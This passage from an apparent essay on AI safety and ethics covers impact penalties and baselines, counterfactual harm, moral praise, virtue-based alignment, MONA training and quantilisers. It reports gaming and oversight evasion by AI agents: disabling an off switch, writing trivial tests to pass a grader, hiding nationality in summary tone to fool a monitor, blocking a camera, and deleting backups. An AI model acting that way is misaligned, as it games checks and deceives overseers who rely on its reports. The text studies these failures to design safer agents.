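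The latest-step baseline passed both tests. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. This creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The penalty can include predicted effects, so that the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. But closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, and once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

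The table covers the version of relative reachability that also penalises delays. The results in the first two columns come from experiments, and those in the last column follow from the argument about the door.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction at the latest step | yes | yes | no |

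One variant avoided the problem on the vase belt. Its penalty counts only permanent losses, so the agent isn't penalised for lifting the vase and has nothing to undo. With inaction from the start as the baseline, this agent passed both belt tests, but it disabled its off switch in a further test. Every agent whose penalty used the starting state as the baseline left the switch alone.

The 2020 paper formally defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the side-effects term remains. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their bonus for preserving future tasks creates no such incentive in a predictable world, provided it filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In the sushi world, the agent took the dish on every attempt without this filter and never with it. A version that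 learned the bonus with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per attempt without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

### Which effects should an agent undo?

The agent should close the door again, because opening it is only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the vase saved, because saving it is the purpose of the task. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version of the door case. Once a car has accelerated towards its destination, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. With the latest-step baseline, the car is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and has no further reason to brake.

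She prefers to measure impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The agent would earn points for every step on which the vase is intact, so it would earn fewer points if it put the vase back on the belt. If designers can't write such a reward function, they could restart the baseline each time the agent receives a reward.

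Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find three faults with rewarding the finished state. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. And an agent that is rewarded for as long as the vase survives has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest instead using a map of causes and effects, so that the agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and could undo everything else. They admit that this works only for tasks with a clear goal, and somebody has to supply the map.

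### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it would make a car on a motorway crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the default at every moment is to do nothing and crash, which would spill the coffee anyway.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which experts might have to design for each task. In her post and the discussion below it, Krakovna instead says that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause.

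Both purposes are reasonable, but one baseline can't always serve both. The right baseline is "the car does nothing" for finding out what the steering prevents, and "the car follows the road" for judging whether the car drove carelessly. The second baseline includes an expectation about how a competent driver behaves, so it raises the same difficulty that Jamieson and Elliot found with the typical person.

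Even a good baseline doesn't show which changes are improvements. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The controller would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. An improvement rule avoids this by also ranking outcomes, but designers find that ranking hard to write down.

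Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects, such as changing next month's weather, so there may be no penalty weight that leaves an agent both useful and low-impact, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, so that random disturbances affect both sides equally, but they knew of no working version.

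### Does efficiency bring maximising back?

Jamieson and Elliot's basic rule has another weakness. If someone can produce a benefit of N or N + 1 with the same effort and certainty, the rule accepts N because both improve the world, although there is no reason to prefer N. They criticise satisficing for allowing this, so they add an efficiency condition to their own theory, requiring that no other act would do more good for the same effort.

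This brings maximising back, but only among acts that take equal effort. People can still choose how hard to try. Someone may volunteer for one evening a week instead of six, as long as they spend that evening on the most useful thing they could do with it. Jamieson and Elliot leave "effort" undefined, and their theory seems open to Slater's later objection that slightly more effort might do vastly more good.

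The efficiency condition is dangerous in a machine with a flawed score. An improvement rule that compares the cloud plans by savings already permits plan E, which deletes all the backups. Suppose that deleting the backups and removing the idle machines each take one command, while the other plans take days of work. The efficiency condition then requires an agent willing to run only one command to delete the backups, because that saves $90,000 and removing the machines saves only $20,000. Limiting the agent's effort gives little protection, since destructive shortcuts are often easy.

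The condition would be more useful if it held irreversible change constant instead of effort. The company could set an allowance for change, and the agent would find the largest saving within it. An allowance of 2 units leads to plan C, 10 units to plan D, and 500 units to plan E. Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact penalty with the right weight makes the agent behave as if it had a fixed limit. A limit may be easier for a company to state than a penalty per unit. The agent would still be maximising, though, and would still need a baseline for counting the units.

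### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea of a baseline into a formula. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, and count only the cases in which the default would have been better:

harm = expected value of max(0, value under the default − actual value)

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, so an agent that maximises survival ranks them equally. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Its harm is therefore 0.1, while the harm of treatment 1 is zero.

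"Counterfactual Harm" proves that an action's expected gain over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In the paper's example of two medical treatments, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a gain of 0.3. A harm-averse agent subtracts an extra multiple of the harm from each action's score, so it prefers treatment 1.

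Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant managing an $80 investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can also make a trade that is certain to add $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes this trade, and with enough aversion it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as effects of its own actions. A harm-averse assistant never lowers the expected return. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, a dose slightly lower than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

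They also prove that an objective based only on actions and outcomes, with no reference to what would otherwise have happened, can't reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will always make an agent with that objective choose a more harmful action when a less harmful one would be at least as valuable. Retraining the agent on the same objective doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are.

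The more important limitation for safety is that the formula depends on the person's real preferences and a correct causal model. If the cloud agent measures value by savings and takes doing nothing as the default, deleting the backups has a benefit of 90 and a harm of zero, so making the agent averse to harm would not change its choice. The formula separates what an agent caused from what would have happened anyway, but it doesn't count any harm that the measure of value leaves out.

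Comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the action can also miss harm when something else would have caused the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A simple comparison shows no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. The paper's definition lets the modeller hold some facts fixed while changing the action. If the modeller holds fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived without the bombing.

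The same gap could matter for impact penalties when several agents work at once. Suppose two cloud agents are each about to delete the same backups. If either had done nothing, the other would have deleted them, so neither incurs a penalty for the loss.

Richens and colleagues can handle such cases with a more complicated version of their formula that follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it gives the modeller too much freedom in choosing the paths. Beckers and colleagues also replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. This lets them say that a doctor harmed a patient who had a rare allergic reaction to a drug prescribed according to the guidelines. If following the guidelines were the default action, an agent that followed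 them could, by definition, do no harm.

Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless acts as harmful, and that it doesn't work for their drug example, where the dose varies continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that the calculation is intractable in general, but expect real disputes to involve few variables. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends their definition to cover amounts of harm.

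Neither side has a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues compare a man who decides not to give a friend some golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure, but in the United States most people would say that only the waiter is harmed, because he had reason to expect the money. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse collision and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer says doing nothing would have hurt him more. Bob says the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered clear. Applying the definition shows that they disagree about which actions were available, but doesn't resolve that disagreement.

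Whoever chooses the default can therefore make an agent look more or less harmful. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's side effects against a null action written into a contract, so that the operator can't pick a more favourable comparison after seeing the charge. That prevents one kind of manipulation, but the parties still have to agree on the contract. The cloud company could specify that every backup must remain recoverable, so that deleting them would count as harm however much it saved. But to write that clause, the company would have to recognise that recoverability matters, even though its score left it out.

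## Can an act be praised without comparing it with its alternatives?

A local improvement rule avoids ranking every option, but it still requires comparison with a baseline. Praise seems to require even less comparison. A manager can thank an engineer for saving $20,000 by removing idle machines, even if the manager hasn't worked out whether a better plan existed. An agent that acted well in this sense might have no reason to search for the highest-scoring plan.

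Praising someone for an act is easily confused with judging the act good or permissible. For a consequentialist, an act's goodness depends on its results. Its permissibility depends on what morality allows, and whether the person deserves praise also depends on why they acted and what they risked or gave up. *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy* (Pummer, 2021) gives ordinary cases in which these judgements differ. Drivers have to use their turn signals but deserve no praise for it. Someone who risks their life to save a stranger from a burning building deserves praise, although morality doesn't require it. Someone who misses an expensive flight to drive an injured cyclist to hospital deserves praise for doing what morality requires.

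### Good compared with what?

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in "Good and Bad Actions" (1997) that a consequentialist can't say whether an act is good, only whether it is better or worse than some alternative. *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, a review of his later book, explains that he rejects a popular test that counts an act as good if the world would have been worse without it.

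If an act is judged against what the agent would otherwise have done, the verdict can change even when the act and its results stay the same. In the cloud bill example, suppose an engineer removes the idle machines, for a net value of 20. The act was good if she would otherwise have done nothing, but bad if she would otherwise have moved the files to cheaper storage, for a net value of 35. If she had been about to delete all the backups, almost anything else she did would count as good. Using one fixed baseline for everybody avoids this problem, but somebody then has to choose the baseline.

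Norcross also denies that a consequentialist can strictly rank acts by different people or at different times. A billionaire's gift of £10,000 and a nurse's gift of £100 can each be better or worse than other things the giver could have done, but neither gift is a better act than the other.

On the scalar view, acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts. Norcross (2006) argues that rules such as "keep your promises" naturally divide acts into right and wrong, because an act either keeps a promise or doesn't. The amount of good an act does is a matter of degree, so a theory based on it has no obvious place to draw a line between right and wrong.

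The philosopher Brian McElwee objected that nothing would be wrong under scalar consequentialism, which is hard to accept. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, replies that "right" can work like "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in Manhattan, and a description that gives its height leaves nothing out. Similarly, giving away 40% of one's income seems right compared with what most people give, but less clearly right compared with giving 50%.

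Sinhababu also argues that judging options by degree makes for better advice. A traveller asks how to get to the airport, and a friend says that the subway is best, a taxi is fine, walking is bad and stealing a car is terrible. If the friend could only approve one option and reject the rest, a taxi would look no better than theft. Degrees do help the adviser, but the traveller still has to choose, and a scalar theory doesn't require any particular choice. People can choose from their own motives, but a program needs a rule, and the simplest one to add to a ranking is to pick the top option.

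Praise can itself be a choice with alternatives. Norcross's *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility* explains that utilitarians can treat praising and blaming as acts and judge them by their consequences. On this view, the manager should thank the engineer if thanks would do more good than silence. Pummer sets this view aside and asks what people deserve. Blaming someone who has become vegetarian but not vegan might be counterproductive, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve blame.

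### Praise for the second-best rescue

Slater adapted Joe Horton's collapsing-building case to criticise willpower satisficing, but Horton originally used it to pose a different puzzle. The passer-by loses both arms whether they save one child or two, so it seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save only one. Horton argued that these claims together implausibly imply that someone who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither.

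Horton's solution is that a person who is willing to save one child ought to save both, but if they are not going to save both, they ought to save one. Pummer's earlier paper *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* (2019) proposes conditional permissions instead. Saving only one child is wrong, but given that the passer-by is not going to save both, they may save one or neither.

Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why the passer-by may walk away but may not save only one child. The passer-by's interest in keeping her arms excuses her from attempting a rescue, but once she gives them up, that interest can't excuse her from saving the second child.

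None of this settles whether someone who gives up their arms and saves one child deserves praise or blame. Pummer argues that a person can do wrong and still deserve more praise than someone who permissibly does nothing. On this account, a person deserves more praise for an act when the moral reasons for it are stronger and when they had a stronger justification for not doing it, such as avoiding a serious injury. A person deserves blame when they do less than the act best supported by moral reasons without enough justification, and the blame increases with the size of the shortfall. Someone who walks away to keep their arms has enough justification to avoid blame but deserves no praise.

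Whether praise outweighs blame depends on the case. If someone sacrifices their legs to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would have saved two, they also let a person die needlessly, and Pummer doubts that they deserve praise overall. In a clearer case, there are two buttons, each of which kills whoever presses it. The red one saves ten strangers, while the green one saves the same ten and also another stranger's finger. It is permissible to press neither, but wrong to press red when green would save more for the same sacrifice. Still, someone who presses red dies to save ten people, so praise seems to outweigh blame.

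Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a life counts for 1,000 and a finger for 10. Saving one of two strangers earns 1,000 in credit and 1,000 in blame, so the balance is unclear. Pressing red earns 10,000 in credit and 10 in blame.

A satisficer might say that pressing red is good enough to be permissible. Pummer answers that an act is never good enough, however much good it does, if it differs from an alternative only in letting someone suffer a significant harm for nothing.

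*Impermissible Altruism*, a reply to Pummer, objects that the person's motive makes no sense. Pummer imagines someone who cares about saving more lives but is unmoved by a few smaller harms. Real donors who give to a second-best charity have understandable reasons, such as the effort of comparing charities or a love of the local symphony orchestra. The person at the buttons knows that green is better and requires the same sacrifice, so their choice of red is hard to evaluate.

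The reply also argues that the case combines two acts. Suppose the person first signs a form agreeing to die, then puts it in a red or a green urn. Signing is praiseworthy, while choosing the red urn is arguably wrong. Pressing the red button does both at once. If this is correct, Pummer hasn't found a single act that is both wrong and praiseworthy overall. But the person is still praised for the sacrifice and blamed for choosing red, so the objection mostly affects how to count acts.

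Elizabeth Harman's "Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes" (2016) separates the judgements in another way. A person can make a moral mistake without doing wrong if moral reasons favour a different act but don't require it. For example, someone might spend a free evening watching television when they should have visited a lonely neighbour. Pummer notes that Harman allows that some of these mistakes are praiseworthy, but they are all permissible, unlike pressing the red button.

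All of these judgements involve a comparison, though not always with the best option.

| Judgement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Norcross: an act is better or worse | the act and a particular alternative |
| Horton: saving only one child is wrong | saving one and saving both at the same cost |
| Pummer: pressing red deserves praise | dying to save ten people and staying alive |
| Pummer: pressing red deserves some blame | pressing red and pressing green |
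| Harman: a permissible act is a mistake | the act and the one that moral reasons favour |

So praising an act requires some idea of what else the person could have done, though not a complete ranking of the alternatives. The manager's thanks for removing idle machines would make little sense if the machines had been about to shut down permanently anyway.

### Building an agent that acts well

AI safety researchers discussed in 2025 whether virtues would make a safer target than outcomes. If developers try to build an AI that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something slightly different, it may seek power, because power helps with almost any large goal. If they aim for a loyal friend and miss by a similar margin, it is much less obvious that taking over the world would be the best way for the AI to fulfil that role. Such an agent could still plan ahead, for instance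 to organise a birthday party, but it would do so out of loyalty.

Richard Ngo argues for this approach in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026). He says that an AI that pursues outcomes has a reason to acquire power, that fixed rules are often too strict or too loose, and that an obedient AI will help a user harm other people. Virtues are more flexible than rules. For example, an AI that only avoids lying may still mislead someone, while an honest one would try to make sure the person understood. Ngo says the main drawback is that virtues leave an AI more room to decide for itself, which makes it harder to tell whether the training worked.

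Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) uses the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person makes the world kinder through kind acts. The formula restricts the means as well as the end. A scientist who cared only about spreading the truth might use bribery or fraud, but one who promotes science scientifically would submit research and let other scientists judge it.

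The approach works only if good acts of a given kind also tend to produce more of that kind, as good mathematics leads to more good mathematics. There are exceptions. If a billionaire offered $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would be dull mathematics but would do the most for the subject.

The harder problem is deciding where an activity ends. Opening a programming tool is plausibly part of an AI mathematician's work, but turning the whole Earth into computers should not be. Grietzer thinks mathematics may have natural boundaries that exclude such acts, but accepts that supporting activities, such as gathering resources, need limits of their own. For example, a marriage-counselling AI on Mars might treat its clients perfectly while stripping the Earth of resources to improve its advice. Grietzer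 proposes that an AI should also do everything kindly, honestly and peacefully.

### Does it become an agent that maximises virtue?

A critic in the 2025 discussion objected that an agent with more power could behave more virtuously, so an agent that values virtue would still seek power. It might even enforce equality on everybody to be an equal partner. A defender replied that the agent takes the virtuous action without optimising for virtue, and the critic asked how anyone could get an agent to do that.

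The answer depends on whether the agent cares about its virtue now or over its whole future. An honest agent of the first kind won't lie today, even if the lie would let it tell a thousand truths next year, whereas an agent that maximises its lifetime total of honest statements would tell the lie. The person who raised the original question accepted that both kinds of agent are conceivable, so we can't tell from the word "virtue" alone which kind training would produce.

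Grietzer offers a decision rule between the two:

value of an act = bounded score for its own virtue + more tightly bounded score for expected future virtue

Suppose an act's own honesty is worth up to 10 points and the honesty it leads to is worth up to 3. A fully honest answer that leads to no further honesty scores 10. A lie that would lead to a great deal of honesty scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent doesn't tell it. A slightly evasive answer that leads to as much honesty might score 8 + 3 = 11, and the agent would choose it over the fully honest answer.

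This is a clear reply to the objection, but it doesn't avoid maximising, because the agent compares every available act and takes the one with the highest total. Grietzer accepts that such choices may still fit the mathematics of maximising expected utility, though with an unusual utility function. The limit on future virtue also gives no protection against an act that gains power and itself scores well. For example, an agent that valued only honesty could take over the company's accounts and tell everyone that it had done so.

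The score for virtue can be wrong too. Commenters on *Aligning to Virtues* pointed out that people have often taken virtues too far, turning courage into recklessness, and that a person can call an attack on an enemy justice. Others asked whom an AI should be kind to and what its duty would be. One argued that an AI running the US aviation regulator should care whether planes crash, not about its own character. Another replied that an AI whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes.

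The exchange about planes is a good argument against a single simple goal, but it doesn't show that virtues are easier to specify. In the cloud bill example, deleting the backups would raise a score for thrift and lower a score for carefulness. The carefulness score works better because it includes some of the information that the savings leave out. Somebody still has to choose the virtues, and one reply under Ngo's post suggests doing this partly by reasoning about their consequences.

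### Rewarding each step

The nearest trained version of these proposals is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind. It uses an overseer's approval of each step, with no measure of virtue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA removes those later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks:

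ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

Suppose a cloud agent edits the program that measures savings, which would let it claim a large saving the following week. Ordinary training reinforces the edit if the later score is high, whereas MONA reinforces it only if it earns a reward or approval at the time. The overseer therefore doesn't have to recognise the trick to avoid reinforcing it, as long as the edit doesn't look useful.

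Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. In one of these, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps on a set of 649 problems, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

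In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision scored +1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly this score. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this.

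The third setting was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a point for each of the two boxes. Ordinary training led to this trick, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result, with cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA. But when a learned overseer supplied the approval, the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the original approval. The original approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a designer with a new task would not have.

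Approval also has to be based on a forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. They therefore say approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

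This makes the overseer the obvious target for manipulation. In the discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a commenter asked whether the agent would just learn to impress its judges. One answer is that a single step is easier to judge than the result of several weeks' work. That is plausible for small steps, but MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

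The method may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward a given expert would earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But the agent would probably not learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose point human experts did not see in advance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

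### From praising an act to choosing one

Praise concerns an act that somebody has already chosen. The manager who thanks an engineer for removing idle machines doesn't have to choose between that plan and cheaper storage, but an agent does. Plans B, C and D could all be praiseworthy, so an agent told to do something praiseworthy would need another rule to choose among them. It would be maximising praise if it took the plan with the most praise, satisficing if it took any plan with enough praise, and close to quantilising if it sampled from plans that engineers often choose and managers usually praise.

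Maximising praise would also be strange. On Pummer's account, people deserve more praise when they give up more, so an agent seeking praise might choose a rescue that requires sacrifice over an easy repair that would prevent the emergency. A person who dies pressing the red button may deserve great credit, but nobody would design a robot to press red when it could press green. If the robot loses nothing that matters to it, it lacks the person's justification for pressing neither button.

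In MONA, the overseer judges an action directly, by predicting how useful it will be before seeing its results. But the overseer still needs some idea of what the alternatives would achieve, and training still pushes the agent towards the action with the highest combined reward. Because the overseer looks ahead rather than the agent, the method's safety depends on what the overseer can foresee. If deleting all the backups takes one step and the overseer considers only savings, a MONA agent will learn to delete them.

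## What happens to these rules when one decision follows another?

So far the cloud agent has made a single choice among five plans. A real agent would review the bill every month, and its earlier decisions would affect later ones. A rule that limits the risk of each decision may not usefully limit the risk of the whole series.

### How small risks multiply

Suppose a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes 20 decisions and faces the same five plans each time. An engineer would delete all the backups once in a thousand decisions, so the chance of at least one deletion in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The quantiliser deletes them once in a hundred decisions, which raises the chance to about 18%.

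That is much worse, but it doesn't break the quantiliser's guarantee. The expected hidden harm of each decision is still at most ten times the engineers', so if the harms of separate decisions add up, the expected total is at most ten times the engineers' total.

The limit fails when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose the company has four backup copies and plan D removes one each time it is chosen. Losing the first three does little damage, but losing the fourth costs $1 million. If engineers choose independently each month, the chance that they pick D four times in a row is 0.099⁴, or about 0.0001. For the quantiliser, the chance is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The expected loss rises from about $96 with the engineers to about $961,000 with the quantiliser.

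Each decision made D ten times likelier, so four decisions made the whole sequence 10,000 times likelier. Over T decisions,

largest possible increase in a sequence's probability = (1/q)ᵀ

When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

The example assumes that engineers ignore how many copies are left. Real engineers would probably notice that they were about to drop the last one. If only one in a million of them would still drop it, the quantiliser would drop it at most once in 100,000 times. A base distribution that depends on the current situation therefore restores much of the protection. But this works only for dangers that people can see building up. If twenty teams each give the same agent access to one more system, perhaps nobody on those teams will know how much access it has in total.

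### Quantilising the whole series

A designer can keep the original guarantee by quantilising once, over complete policies. The agent ranks whole series of decisions by their total score, keeps the top tenth of the series that engineers would produce, and picks one. However long a series is, the agent is at most ten times as likely to choose it as the engineers would be.

The alternative is to use a much larger q for each decision. For four decisions, q has to be about 0.56, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. The table compares these options, counting only losses caused by choosing D four times.

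| How the agent decides | Chance of losing all four copies | Average saving per decision ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the engineers | 0.01% | 20 |
| Quantilises each decision, q = 0.1 | 96% | 50 |
| Quantilises each decision, q = 0.56 | 0.1% | 31 |
| Quantilises the whole series, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 34 |

For the same protection, quantilising the whole series saves more than gently quantilising each decision. Both save much less than the dangerous version, and the gap widens as the series gets longer. Over 20 decisions, the top tenth of the engineers' series saves only about 26 per decision, because good and bad months tend to even out. Gently quantilising each decision would need q = 0.89 and save 22.5 per decision, hardly more than copying the engineers.

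Over a long series of decisions, either a quantiliser's guarantee weakens exponentially or its advantage over the people it learned from shrinks, depending on how the designer sets it up.

Quantilising whole policies also needs a base distribution over whole policies, which is harder to get than one over single decisions. A company may have thousands of records of single decisions but only a few dozen of complete projects. It could build the distribution from a model that predicts one decision at a time, but then the model's errors multiply too. If the model gives D twice its true probability at each step, it makes four D's in a row 16 times too likely, even before any quantilising.

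Computation is another obstacle, because choosing among five plans at each of 20 decisions gives about 95 trillion possible series. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, a post by the SatisfIA project, notes that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent can be in, so "naive" quantilising over full policies soon becomes intractable. An agent can avoid listing every series by drawing ten complete ones from a model of the engineers and keeping the best. As with best-of-n sampling for language models, this makes no series more than ten times as likely as it was under the model. The agent would still need a good simulation of how the company's systems respond to each decision.

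Carey's game-playing quantilisers took a similar shortcut by selecting complete recordings of human play, but a neural network then learned to copy those recordings one move at a time. A network that makes small errors at every move may end up in positions that none of the recorded players reached.

### Limiting where the agent ends up

One way to protect a series of decisions without ranking every policy uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. In the backup example, that includes the number of copies left.

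The designer starts with a reference policy, such as the engineers' usual behaviour, and assumes that each state has some unknown hidden harm of zero or more. The designer knows only that this harm averages at most h under the reference policy. For any new policy, the best guarantee is then

guaranteed value = expected score − h × largest visit ratio

The visit ratio of a state is the share of time the agent spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there. Both shares can give earlier moments more weight than later ones. A policy is quantilal if it maximises the guaranteed value. For a single decision, the formula gives the same guarantee as ordinary quantilising, such as 30.5 for the cloud bill at q = 0.1.

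This formula works in the example of the four backup copies. An agent that chose D nearly every month would reach the state with no copies left about 10,000 times as often as the engineers do. The penalty would then be about 10,000 times h, so the agent would choose a different policy. A cap on actions would not prevent this loss because D is a fairly ordinary action, even though having no backups is a very unusual state.

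A quantilal policy, like an ordinary optimal one, can be computed in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The agent needs to keep track of only the current state and the time, or just the state if later rewards shrink by a fixed proportion at each step. However, it may have to randomise, which an ordinary maximiser never needs to do in an MDP. The policy also can't be described as sampling from a top fraction of states, because an agent can't move directly to any state it chooses.

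The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and that harm adds up from state to state. If the designer leaves the number of backup copies out of the state, the method does not protect against losing them all.

### When the reward is wrong in a few places

Quantilising can also help when nobody can supply examples of human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies MDPs in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

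The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knew everything about its environment. If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can guarantee low regret. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and consider a second environment in which each reward r is replaced by 1 − r. Corruption can make the two environments look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

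To get a positive result, the paper makes several assumptions:

- at most k of the N states have a corrupted reward;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes;
- good states are common, so that at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, since the highest reward it observes may be false. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can do just as badly. It may settle on the observed reward it considers the best sign of a good state, and that reward could come from a corrupted state.

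The quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states should qualify, and no more than k of them can be corrupted. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − k ÷ ((1 − δ)N))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(k/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupted, the regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the other two agents.

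Probabilities don't multiply for this agent because it makes only one random choice and keeps to it. The model allows this by letting the agent stay in a good state forever, which the paper acknowledges is seldom possible outside toy problems. The agent also samples evenly from states instead of from human behaviour, so its safety depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupted ones.

If the agent can't stay in one state, the rule can be extended to choose at random among high-scoring policies, but the paper explains why this can fail. If there are a thousand routes to the shower, there may be a thousand high-scoring policies that all get their reward from the same faulty sensor, so picking one at random doesn't help. In the paper's solution, each candidate policy must get its reward from a separate group of states, and the agent is more likely to choose a policy supported by a larger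 group. The resulting guarantee is weak because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state. The paper describes this version as unsuitable for practical use.

The simpler agent was tested on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table compares the agent's average true reward over 100 runs with that of Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximise observed reward.

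| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

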